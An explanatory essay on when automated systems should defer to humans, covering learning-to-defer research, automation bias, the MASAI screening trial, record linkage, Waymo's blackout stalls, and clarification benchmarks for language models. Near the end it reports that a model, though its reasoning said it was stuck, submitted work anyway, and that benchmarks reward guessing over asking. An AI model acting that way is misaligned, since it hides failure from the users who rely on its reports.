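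In their model, the robot can't question an order, but an office assistant can. In the earlier example, the assistant was 99% sure that the user meant Patel, and an answer of "Moreno" was wrong about two times out of three. If the user answers "Moreno", the assistant can point out that these drafts normally go to Patel and ask again. If the second answer is also wrong 2% of the time, independently of the first, a user who repeats "Moreno" means it in 96% of cases. A second question therefore makes the user's answer reliable, provided the user reads the question.

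There is also a moral objection to overriding people. Milli and colleagues measure success by how well the outcome satisfies the person's preferences, but if a choice belongs to the user, making it for them wrongs them even when they like the result. The examples of the toddler and the child in the car are persuasive partly because neither has a right to control the vehicle, so we can learn little from them about overriding competent adults in their own affairs.

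### Comparing errors case by case

When a system defers because of a person's information or skill, it needs more than its own confidence to decide which cases to pass on. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, point out that Chow's rule, which uses only that confidence, is right only if the person is equally reliable on every case. In their alternative, "learning to defer", the system also learns where the person tends to be right or wrong.

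One example is software that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, but is unreliable on the rare form without pigment. A rule based on confidence would send those cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognizing that form, the software should make the prediction despite its uncertainty. For diseases the doctor knows well, the software should defer even when it is fairly confident.

According to Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, a system minimizes errors if it defers whenever the person is at least as likely as the system to be right on that case, and decides the case itself otherwise.

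The following made-up figures show how much the two rules can differ. Software and a radiologist each read two equally common kinds of chest X-ray. One kind shows a faint shadow that is hard for anyone to interpret. The other shows a distinct shadow that looks like disease, but the patient's notes, which only the radiologist can read, often mention an earlier operation that explains it.

| Kind of X-ray | Software is right | Radiologist is right | Result if software defers below 80% confidence | Result if the more reliable one decides |
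|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint shadow | 70% | 60% | 60% (radiologist) | 70% (software) |
| Distinct shadow | 90% | 99% | 90% (software) | 99% (radiologist) |
| Average | 80% | 79.5% | 75% | 84.5% |

The confidence rule does worse than either the software or the radiologist would alone, because it sends the radiologist the wrong cases. Changing the threshold wouldn't solve this, because any threshold high enough to defer the distinct shadows would also defer the faint ones. The software's confidence is perfectly calibrated in this example, but it contains no information about the radiologist.

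One way to apply the better rule is to train the software to read X-rays, train a second model to predict when the radiologist will be right, and compare the two. Mozannar and Sontag show that this can fail when the software is too simple to learn every kind of case, because it uses part of its limited capacity on cases the radiologist will handle anyway. Suppose 60% of cases are of a type the radiologist always gets right, and the radiologist is right on 65% of the rest. Software trained on all cases might be right 70% of the time on both types. If the radiologist handled the first type and the software handled the rest, their combined accuracy would be 88%. If the software instead specialized in the second type and reached 95% there, the combined accuracy would be 98%.

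Their method therefore trains both parts together by adding "defer" to the software's list of possible answers. Training rewards the software for the correct answer on every past case, and also for deferring on cases the expert got right. The designer can reduce the weight of the correct answer on those cases so that the software concentrates on the ones the expert got wrong.

This requires a record of the expert's decisions on cases whose correct answers are known. Such records are hard to get, and Madras and colleagues tested their method with partly simulated decision-makers. A record of one radiologist's mistakes may not apply to another, although Madras and colleagues suggest pooling decisions from many people, who tend to share some weaknesses. They also warn that deferring can be unfair. If doctors are less accurate for one group of patients, the software should defer less often for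 that group. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) lists more recent research on choosing among several experts, handling missing records of their decisions and adapting as conditions change.

### How people and AI perform together

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments that measured whether people and AI do better together than alone. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed each result as the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores, where 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

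In the review, people working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. The result depended mainly on which one that was. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, with a gain of 0.46 over people alone. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54. One study in the review found both patterns with the same type of interface and an equally accurate AI.

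| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust an AI's advice. People who are barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews have no good basis for overruling the AI.

These results don't directly show whether deferral works. In more than 95% of the systems, the person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision in every case, whereas a system that defers passes only some cases to a person. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to people and AI in advance. Their average gain was 0.22, but the margin of error ran from a loss of 0.42 to a gain of 0.87. The comparison is also demanding, because a designer often doesn't know beforehand whether the person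 or the AI will do better. All the experiments scored performance, so they provide evidence about people's skill but not about their right to decide.

The shortfall also appears in research on generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, an update of the analysis, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) covered 420 papers, nearly all of them new to it. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than whichever did better alone, people or AI, by 0.35. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the shortfall was absent when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023. That might suggest that people were learning to work with AI, but the update doesn't support this.

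The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, since most studies never tested the AI alone. Leaving out eight unusual experiments reduces the shortfall to 0.20. AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction, and the researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage. A second AI model checked the figures from another 30 papers and found no errors. Performance was better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, which supports having a system defer some decisions rather than advise on all of them. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis for further experiments, because the studies that split tasks this way may have differed in other ways.

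### Automation bias

One reason combinations fall short is automation bias. A recent trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested it on 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. In mid-2025, each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the doctors got the original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the patients.

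Doctors given the original recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given recommendations with errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. That difference is averaged over all six cases, so if the errors had no effect on the three unaltered cases, they lowered scores on the other three by more than 20 points. Using the advice was optional, and about 70% of doctors in each group used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

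The trial shows that trained doctors can be misled. Because it had no group without AI and no group without the training, it doesn't show whether the training helped or whether the doctors would have done better with no advice. Half of the recommendations were wrong, which is probably a far higher share than doctors would encounter in practice.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an earlier experiment that found a larger effect. In it, 27 radiologists rated mammograms (X-rays of the breast) with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

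This matters for any system that shows its best guess when it defers, because those are the cases where the guess is most likely to be wrong. Suppose the guess is right in 60% of the deferred cases and readers respond to it as they did in the experiment. Very experienced readers would be right 68% of the time, but inexperienced readers would be right only 56% of the time, so the system would do better to act on its own guess than to ask an inexperienced reader. The experiment exaggerated both trust and error rates, so these figures illustrate the risk but don't predict how accurate readers would be in practice.

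Hiding the system's guess until the person has answered works only if the person keeps to a correct judgment after seeing the guess. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in tissue images before they saw an AI's advice. After seeing it, they switched to the AI's side of an important cut-off in 67 of 560 assessments, correcting 29 mistakes and overturning 38 correct judgments. To get an independent opinion, a system should therefore record the first answer and treat any later change as separate evidence.

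Making corrections easy may also help. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people who reviewed an AI's suggested labels. They corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra effort and when they viewed AI more favorably.

People sometimes rely on a machine too little. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 doctors scored 76% on difficult cases with GPT-4 and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors must have ignored or failed to obtain much of the help it could have provided, though the trial didn't determine why.

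### Two readers or one

The strongest evidence that a system can direct people's attention well comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this procedure or to one in which software scored each scan for cancer risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. A person read every scan, so the software determined only how much human attention each one received.

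*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The table adds the detection rates and workload from an earlier analysis, as Sánchez reports them. Interval cancers are those diagnosed after a screening has found nothing, either before the next screening or within two years of the last one.

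| | With AI | Two readers for every scan |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Reading workload | 44% lower | – |

The workload figure implies that nearly nine in ten scans had only one reader. The main question was whether this would cause more cancers to be missed. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the new procedure if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more in interval cancers. The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the procedure passed. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports fewer missed cancers in its headline, based on 82 interval cancers compared with 93, but a difference that small could easily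 be chance.

The rise in the share of cancers found is statistically significant, but it comes mostly from finding more cancers at screening and only slightly from fewer cancers appearing afterwards. Adding the first two rows of the table gives about 8.0 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 6.8 without. Random assignment should have given both groups nearly the same number of women with cancer. Some of the extra 1.2 may be cancers that the software helped find years early, which is the purpose of screening. Others may be cancers that would never have caused harm, in which case treating them did not help the women. Sánchez notes that the trial measured neither such overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer.

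The trial also can't separate the effect of sorting the scans from that of marking suspicious areas. The markings could have caused automation bias. In a small eye-tracking study that Sánchez cites, readers found 39% of the cancers that an AI had failed to mark, compared with 71% when they read without AI. MASAI found no sign that this did serious harm overall, but its readers worked with real patients and a mostly reliable system, whereas the researchers in the smaller study deliberately chose many cases that the AI got wrong.

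MASAI sorted scans by the software's risk score alone, without considering which cancers radiologists tend to miss. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, the version used in MASAI gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers radiologists had found at screening, but to only 45.0% of interval cancers. A newer version raised the first figure to 93.5% and left the second almost unchanged. Under MASAI's rule, more than half of the scans from women with interval cancers would therefore go to a single reader. A rule also trained on radiologists' past mistakes might send more of those scans to a second reader, although some of these cancers were probably not yet visible to anyone.

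## Sending doubtful cases to a team of reviewers

When a system sends its doubtful cases to paid staff, the same few people answer questions for thousands of users or machines. Each question takes up time that another may need, so the delay it causes depends on how many others are waiting. Statisticians faced a version of this problem long before driverless cars existed, when they worked out which cases clerks should check by hand.

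### Fellegi and Sunter's rule

Record linkage means deciding whether two records, such as one in a hospital's files and one in an insurer's, describe the same person. According to LIMSWiki's *Record linkage*, Howard Newcombe laid the foundations of the modern method in 1959 and gave more weight to agreement on rarer values. Two records that share an unusual surname are more likely to describe the same person than two that share "Smith". Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter turned this into a general rule in *A Theory for Record Linkage* (1969).

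A program first notes which fields of the two records agree. It then calculates a likelihood ratio, which compares how common that pattern of agreement is in two situations:

*R* = P(pattern, if the records describe one person) / P(pattern, if they describe two people)

Under the rule as *Record Linkage* (Lahiri and Law, 2015) presents it, the program links the records if *R* is at or above an upper cut-off, keeps them apart if *R* is at or below a lower one, and sends everything in between to clerks. The cut-offs follow from the rates of false links and missed links that the designer is willing to accept.

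Suppose two records of the same person agree on surname 90% of the time, on birth date 95% and on postcode 80%, because people marry, move and mistype. For two different people, the figures are 1%, 0.1% and 5%. (All these numbers are made up.) One record says "Keller, born 4 May 1984, postcode 8001" and the other says "Brandt, born 4 May 1984, postcode 3011". Only the birth dates agree, so

*R* = (0.1 × 0.95 × 0.2) / (0.99 × 0.001 × 0.95) ≈ 20.

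Even a ratio of 20 may not be enough to conclude that Keller and Brandt are one person, because most of the pairs a program compares belong to different people. The table shows the expected results for 10,000 pairs that belong together and a million that don't, if the designer accepts about 60 false links and 50 missed ones.

| Fields that agree | *R* | Pairs from one person | Pairs from two people | Decision |
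|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 1,368,000 | 6,840 | Under 1 | Link |
| Surname and birth date | 18,000 | 1,710 | 10 | Link |
| Birth date and postcode | 1,535 | 760 | 50 | Link |
| Surname and postcode | 72 | 360 | 500 | Clerk |
| Birth date only | 20 | 190 | 940 | Clerk |
| Surname only | 0.95 | 90 | 9,490 | Clerk |
| Postcode only | 0.08 | 40 | 49,450 | Keep apart |
| None | 0.001 | 10 | 939,560 | Keep apart |

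The Keller and Brandt records go to a clerk, along with about 11,570 other pairs. In 17% of the pairs that agree only on birth date, both records belong to the same person.

Fellegi and Sunter proved that no other rule with the same two error rates leaves fewer pairs undecided. Every pattern the program decides itself leaves fewer pairs for the clerks but uses up some of the permitted errors. Linking the patterns with the highest *R* first removes the most true matches from the clerks' pile for each false link. If the program instead linked the pairs that agree on surname and postcode, and sent clerks the ones that agree on birth date and postcode, the pile would stay almost the same size, but false links would rise from about 60 to about 510. If a cut-off falls in the middle of a pattern, the program can decide a random selection of that pattern's pairs, so that it uses up the permitted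 errors exactly.

The designer still has to choose the error rates, which determine how much work the clerks get. Most of their pile is the 9,580 pairs that agree only on surname, of which 90 are true matches. Clerks would spend 160 hours on these pairs at a minute each, checking 106 for every match they found. A designer who accepts 140 missed links instead of 50 can shrink the pile to about 1,990 pairs.

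The theorem requires correct probabilities for whole patterns. Multiplying the probabilities for each field, as in the Keller example, treats the fields as independent, which they aren't. Relatives often share a surname and a postcode, and twins also share a birth date. The theorem also doesn't cover whether the clerks' answers are accurate. A clerk who sees only the same three fields can add little, but one who can look up an old address may settle the case.

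The theorem also does not take into account when the pairs arrive. This is harmless for old records, which can wait until a clerk is free.

### Questions that arrive together

A car in the middle of an intersection can't wait long. Suppose a fleet of driverless cars has 70 remote agents, and each question takes an agent 30 seconds. Together they can answer 140 questions a minute. If 1,000 questions arrive within two minutes, the agents answer 280 in that time and 720 are left waiting, which is about five minutes of work. (The timings and the number of questions are invented.)

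An hourly average would not show this. If no other questions arrived in that hour, the agents would have been busy for only 12% of it, and a manager might conclude from that figure that the company had too many of them.

The averages are safe to use when questions arise independently, because busy moments then even out. But a single event can raise many questions at once. If a traffic light fails, every car that reaches it may need the same confirmation, and if a whole district loses power, cars at hundreds of intersections may need it at the same time. The formula compares the burden of one question with the harm of one wrong guess, so asking can be the correct choice for each car and still leave the fleet stuck.

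### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation helped black out nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote agent and wait for the answer before proceeding.

In the timeline that Waymo (2026) gave California's Public Utilities Commission, some signals failed as early as noon, but the cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 3 p.m., Waymo began returning cars because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose far above their usual number, agents took longer to reply, and some cars stood still at dark intersections. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended the service and stepped up its efforts to park cars or call them back to the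 depot. But the city's emergency director, Mary Ellen Carroll, said at a hearing in March that problems with the cars began almost immediately, The Voice of San Francisco reports.

The cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 cars were in the affected area at some point, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After over 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. The total includes stops caused by ordinary traffic, so it doesn't show how many cars were waiting for an agent. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that is the number of stops, not the number of cars.

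Even a small share of badly placed cars did harm. SFCTA reports that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. City staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold. The blackout therefore overloaded a second team as the first fell behind.

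Waymo explains that it introduced the confirmation requests early in its deployment, out of caution, and that they had worked in smaller outages. It was still using a rule from when it had fewer cars. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the trouble looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault. He thought Waymo should have suspended the service sooner. Waymo told the March hearing that it had wanted passengers to reach their destinations, and that the power company's estimates of when power would return had been too optimistic.

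Smith speculates in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the company may also have sorted and assigned requests badly, which can make delays much longer than a staff shortage alone would. Pictures from that day showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. In such a jam, an agent who answers a request from the car at the back can't get it moving until someone frees the car at the front.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals, and it can now mark a region as blacked out. Cars in that region then "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", said Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Waymo also told the hearing that it had created a kind of triage for urgent problems and given its hotline staff more training.

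The regional message is a sensible remedy if it gives the cars better information. A car that has received word of the outage can reasonably infer that the signal is dead, so asking a reviewer adds little. But Waymo also says the cars will cross such intersections "more decisively", and outsiders can't tell how much of that comes from better information and how much from accepting more risk.

### What the staffing figures leave out

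*Advice, not control* (Waymo, 2026) reports that, as of February 17, 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one agent for every 43 cars. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the fleet had grown to 4,488 by November, so the ratio is out of date unless Waymo has hired agents at the same pace.

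Waymo described the agents' work in a letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026). A car sends a request, an agent from a shared pool answers it, and the car can use the advice or reject it. The exchange takes seconds on average, and in the vast majority of cases the car resolves the matter before an agent replies. Agents don't watch or drive the cars. About half of them work in Arizona and Michigan, and the rest work in the Philippines.

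Two details in the letter suggest that 70 agents may provide less capacity than the number implies. Waymo certifies agents for particular kinds of request, so only some may be able to answer a given question. It also bases staffing on past requests, broken down by city and time of day, and on the expected number of trips and miles. This forecast should work well on an ordinary Saturday, but it can't predict a substation fire.

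Senator Edward J. Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, wrote to seven companies that run driverless vehicles. His office's March 2026 report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, found that all seven refused to disclose how often remote staff step in to help. Waymo calls the rate a trade secret and argues that the raw number of requests is not material, since the cars resolve most of them on their own.

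That is a fair objection to using the number to measure how well the cars drive. But judging whether 70 agents are enough requires knowing how many requests arrive in the busiest minutes, how long an answer takes and how long the longest waits are. A service that nearly always answers at once but occasionally takes ten minutes can still average a few seconds. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo withheld even the number of stops during the blackout. Waymo released that number three weeks later. At the March hearing, it declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic or when it would have more capacity.

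### A wrong answer about a school bus

Quick answers can also be wrong. On January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was picking up children in Austin, Texas. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, which means traffic must wait. The car sent its remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed it, and nobody crashed. This account comes from the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), which doesn't yet give a probable cause.

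All seven companies had assured Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but he cites the Austin case in his report as a reason to doubt this. A car can reject a suggested path when its sensors show a cyclist there. But when it sends a question because it can't interpret its sensor data, it has little to check the answer against. Markey also asks whether the agent held an American driver's license, but the agent was in Michigan, so the case isn't evidence against using staff overseas.

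A wrong "no" sent the car past a bus that was loading children, while a wrong "yes" would have kept it waiting a little longer. Waymo could therefore accept a "yes" from one agent but require a second to confirm a "no". If each agent wrongly answered "no" 2% of the time, independently of the other, both would do so 0.04% of the time. In practice the improvement would be smaller, because both agents would see the same unclear picture. Each confirmation would also take another 30 seconds of staff time, so a company would have to reserve it for questions where a mistake could injure someone.

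### Keeping the queue short

A company could reduce a backlog by hiring more agents, but it would need 250 of them to answer the 1,000 questions in the invented example within two minutes. Most would have nothing to do on a normal day. The table compares some alternatives to hiring, using the same invented timings.

| Change | Questions asked | Still waiting after two minutes | Time to clear the rest |
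|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 720 | 5.1 minutes |
| Agents take 20 seconds instead of 30 | 1,000 | 580 | 2.8 minutes |
| Twice as many agents | 1,000 | 440 | 1.6 minutes |
| Cars ask half as often | 500 | 220 | 1.6 minutes |
| One answer covers 900 of the questions | 101 | 0 | – |

Sending reviewers half as many cases clears the queue as quickly as doubling the number of reviewers. Rushing the reviewers helps less and probably leads to more wrong answers.

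The designer can make cars ask less during a surge by lowering the confidence threshold as the queue grows. Suppose a wrong decision costs $500, agents answer wrongly 1% of the time, and a question costs $1 when an agent is free. By the earlier formula, a car should ask if it is less than 98.8% sure. If the car has to wait five minutes and each minute in traffic costs $4, the question costs $21 and the threshold falls to 94.8%. A car that is 96% sure should therefore ask when an agent is free but go ahead when the wait is five minutes.

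Even this threshold is too high, because it doesn't account for the other cars waiting. An agent who spends 30 seconds on one question while 720 others wait adds about five minutes to their combined waiting time. But a threshold that falls as the queue grows lets the system act with less confidence when conditions are unusual and its confidence is least reliable. For decisions that could kill someone, the threshold should stay where it is and the car should wait somewhere safe.

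Applying one answer to many similar cases, as with Waymo's regional message, avoids that trade-off, but a wrong answer then affects every car. If agents answer 1,000 questions separately and get 1% wrong, an average of ten cars receive bad advice. If a single answer covers all 1,000 and has the same 1% chance of being wrong, the average is still ten, but there is a 1% chance that all 1,000 cars receive bad advice together. The shared answer therefore deserves much more care. The separate answers would take more than eight hours of staff time, so having five people spend ten minutes on the shared one still saves time. The company should also limit the answer to one area and let it expire. The answer can settle whether the signals are out, but each car still has to check whether the intersection is clear.

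The harm a long queue can cause depends on what the system does while it waits. Several companies told Markey that their cars would stop safely, typically at the side of the road, if they lost contact with remote staff. During the blackout, however, Waymo's cars were still in contact with agents, who were slow to respond, and some of the cars stood in the intersection. A designer can treat a late answer like a lost connection, so that the car pulls over after, say, 30 seconds without a reply. According to Markey's report, this assumes the car can find a safe place without help, and in gridlock there may be none. It is therefore better for a car to look for a place to wait before it enters the intersection.

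Agents should also answer the most urgent questions first, even if others have waited longer. A car blocking an ambulance comes before one parked at the curb, and a car with four others stuck behind it comes before any of those four. This requires software that tracks where the cars are relative to each other, which Smith notes may be difficult for companies whose systems treat every car separately.

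A company can also reduce the number of cars that might request help. Zoox, another robotaxi company, told Markey that it monitors its remote staff's workload in real time and, if necessary, brings in more people, moves work to another center or makes fewer robotaxis available. Waymo took about 55 minutes to suspend its service after requests surged. In the invented example, 500 questions a minute arrive but the staff can answer only 140. An alert based on the arrival rate would go off within the first minute, whereas one based on the hourly average would never go off, because the staff would appear idle for most of the hour.

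## Training and testing language models to ask

A robotaxi company decides when its cars consult its staff, but a language model has millions of users in different situations, so whether it asks or guesses depends largely on its training. For years that training favored guessing, and in the tests described earlier, models often identified a question as ambiguous but answered it without asking for clarification.

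### Why models learned to guess

Companies train chat models partly on people's ratings. A rater compares two or more possible responses in a conversation and picks the best, and training makes the model more likely to write responses like the one picked. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspected that this was why models seldom asked clarifying questions. The rater never sees what the model would have done with the user's answer, so a clarifying question looks unfinished next to a response that assumes one interpretation of the request.

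Suppose ten people ask who won last year's football championship, and six of them mean American football while four mean soccer. If each compares an answer about American football with the question "Which kind of football?", the six will probably prefer the answer. A model trained on the majority's preference then learns to assume American football.

Zhang and colleagues moved the rating to after the next exchange. Simulated users, each with a particular reading in mind, reply to the clarifying question, and the model then gives each of them a final answer. The method counts how many users get the answer they wanted. In the football example, six of ten users get it from the direct answer, and all ten can get it after the clarifying question. If all the users mean the same thing, the two options tie and the tie is broken in favor of the direct answer, so the model also learns not to ask unnecessary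 questions.

In tests on trivia questions with three small models, this method improved a combined measure of correct and complete answers by 4% to 5% compared with training on single replies. It also made models about 3% more accurate at deciding when to ask. The gains are modest, but they support the explanation. However, the tie rule gives almost no weight to the effort of answering a question. A question that satisfied 61 users in 100 would beat a direct answer that satisfied 60, even though all 100 users would have to reply for one more to be satisfied.

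Benchmarks also pushed models to guess rather than ask. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) point out in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* that the usual coding tests supply complete instructions and score only the result, so an agent that fills a gap with a lucky guess gets the same score as one that checked. Most of these tests also have nobody to answer questions, so a guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average, while stopping to ask earns nothing.

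Since 2024, researchers have started training models on whole conversations, some benchmarks have started scoring the questions models ask, and coding agents such as Claude Code have gained a built-in tool for asking users questions.

### What developers tell their models

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which sets out the rules OpenAI wants its models to follow, treats a misunderstood task as a safety risk. Its example is an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". The model should consider which of its actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". The commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the headings of an earlier version, including a guideline that the model should state its assumptions and ask when appropriate. Guidelines are the rules that give way most easily to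 what a user or developer wants.

OpenAI revised the document on August 18, 2026. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the revision clarified how models should handle false premises and added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits. The notes mention no change to the advice on asking.

Anthropic said in its study of Claude Code's stops that it trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous. OpenAI's wording is closer to the cost formula because it focuses on actions where a wrong assumption would matter. Neither statement gives a threshold for asking, so only testing can show how often a model asks and whether it asks about the right things.

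### Removing details from coding tasks

In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) started with 500 real reports of software problems that experts had judged complete, and had GPT-4o write a vaguer summary of each. Agents then tried to fix the software under three conditions: with the full report, with only the summary, or with the summary and a simulated user who had the full report. The simulated user could tell the agent which files to change, but otherwise answered only from the report and said so when it didn't have the information.

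Models solved up to 74% more problems with access to the user than when they worked from the summary alone. Claude Sonnet 4, the best of the six models at using the answers, solved 89% as many problems as it did with the full report, while Llama 3.1 solved 54% as many as it did with the full report. But the instructions in this part of the test required models to ask, because most wouldn't otherwise. The 74% therefore measures how much answers help an agent that asks, not how likely it is to ask without being told to.

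In a second experiment, each agent got either a full report or a summary and could choose whether to ask. Its instructions mentioned that it could ask, told it to check that it had everything it needed, or said that asking was critical to success. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the share of summaries where the model failed to ask, and the second is the share of full reports where it asked needlessly.

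| Model | Told it could ask | Told to check first | Told asking was critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% / 8% | 42% / 10% | 18% / 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% / 0% | 9% / 24% | 10% / 36% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 31% / 30% | 83% / 8% | 94% / 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% / 46% | 9% / 95% | 6% / 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% |

Stronger instructions made Llama ask about nearly everything, made DeepSeek ask less, and had no effect on Qwen. Only Claude Sonnet 4 improved in both respects. These models are now old, but the table shows that an instruction that helps one model can make another much worse, which is a good reason to retest a product's instructions whenever its model changes.

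The test was also easier than ordinary work in one way. The summaries left out more than real vague reports do, especially code and error messages, and the gaps were present from the start. In ordinary work, an agent often discovers a gap only after reading the files.

### Gaps that appear during the work

HiL-Bench, which Trinh and colleagues built at the data company Scale AI, has 300 tasks, half software repairs and half database queries. Human annotators put three to five flaws in each task, 1,131 in total. Of these, 42% are missing facts that the task requires, as when a task asks for the number of "quick pit stops" in a set of races without defining "quick". Another 36% are ambiguities, such as a request for "countries in the Middle East", and 22% are contradictions.

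Most of the gaps become apparent only when the agent explores the code or data. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 found 11% of the gaps when it had to ask its questions without access to the databases, compared with 61% when it could explore them. Asking everything at the start is usually kindest to the user, but it would have missed most of these gaps.

The agent can send a question to a simulated person at any time. Another language model compares the question with the list of gaps. If the question is about one of the gaps, the agent gets the missing information. Otherwise, it gets only the words "irrelevant question". The researchers kept a task only if agents without this help almost never solved it and at least one model usually solved it when given all the information.

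They score the questions with a measure called Ask-F1. Precision, *P*, is the share of the agent's questions that were about a real gap. Recall, *R*, is the share of the gaps that its questions resolved. Then

Ask-F1 = 2 × *P* × *R* / (*P* + *R*).

Suppose a task has five gaps, and an agent resolves four of them by asking 50 questions, of which only four are relevant. Its recall is 80% and its precision is 8%, so its score is 2 × 0.08 × 0.80 / 0.88 = 14.5%. An ordinary average of precision and recall would be 44%. An agent that resolved the same four gaps with five questions would score 80%.

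The formula has two weaknesses for a designer. It gives every gap the same weight, so failing to ask which records to delete lowers the score no more than failing to ask about a date format. It also counts a question as relevant even if the agent has already asked about the same gap, so repeating a good question doesn't lower the score.

In April 2026, four leading models solved 75% to 89% of the tasks when given full information and 4% to 24% when they had to decide whether to ask. A task counted as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded. The results differed between the two kinds of task.

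| Model | Databases: full information | Databases: had to ask | Databases: Ask-F1 | Software: full information | Software: had to ask | Software: Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 22.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 32.1% | 67.3% | 1.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 44.5% | 84.7% | 5.3% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 57.5% | 69.1% | 9.4% | 29.9% |

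Trinh and colleagues attribute the weaker results on software to the models' knowledge of general engineering practice, which gives them a plausible default for almost any gap. The two GPT models rarely detected that anything was missing. Claude did so more often but didn't always act on it. In 45% of its failures of one kind, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway.

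### From 24 to 80 in eight months

By December 2026, Meta's Muse Wonder led the table on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page with 79.67, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.33 and Grok 4.7 with 76.00. The margins of error are more than four points, so the order of these three means little. The text above the table still lists the spring's best model, Claude Opus 4.6, as the leader with 24%.

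The table doesn't label its scores, but they are almost certainly the share of tasks solved, not Ask-F1. Most of them correspond to a whole number of tasks out of 300, such as 239 for Muse Wonder. GPT-5.4's score of 9.67 is also close to the 9.3% of tasks it solved across both kinds in April, and far below its Ask-F1 at the time, which was above 32% for each kind.

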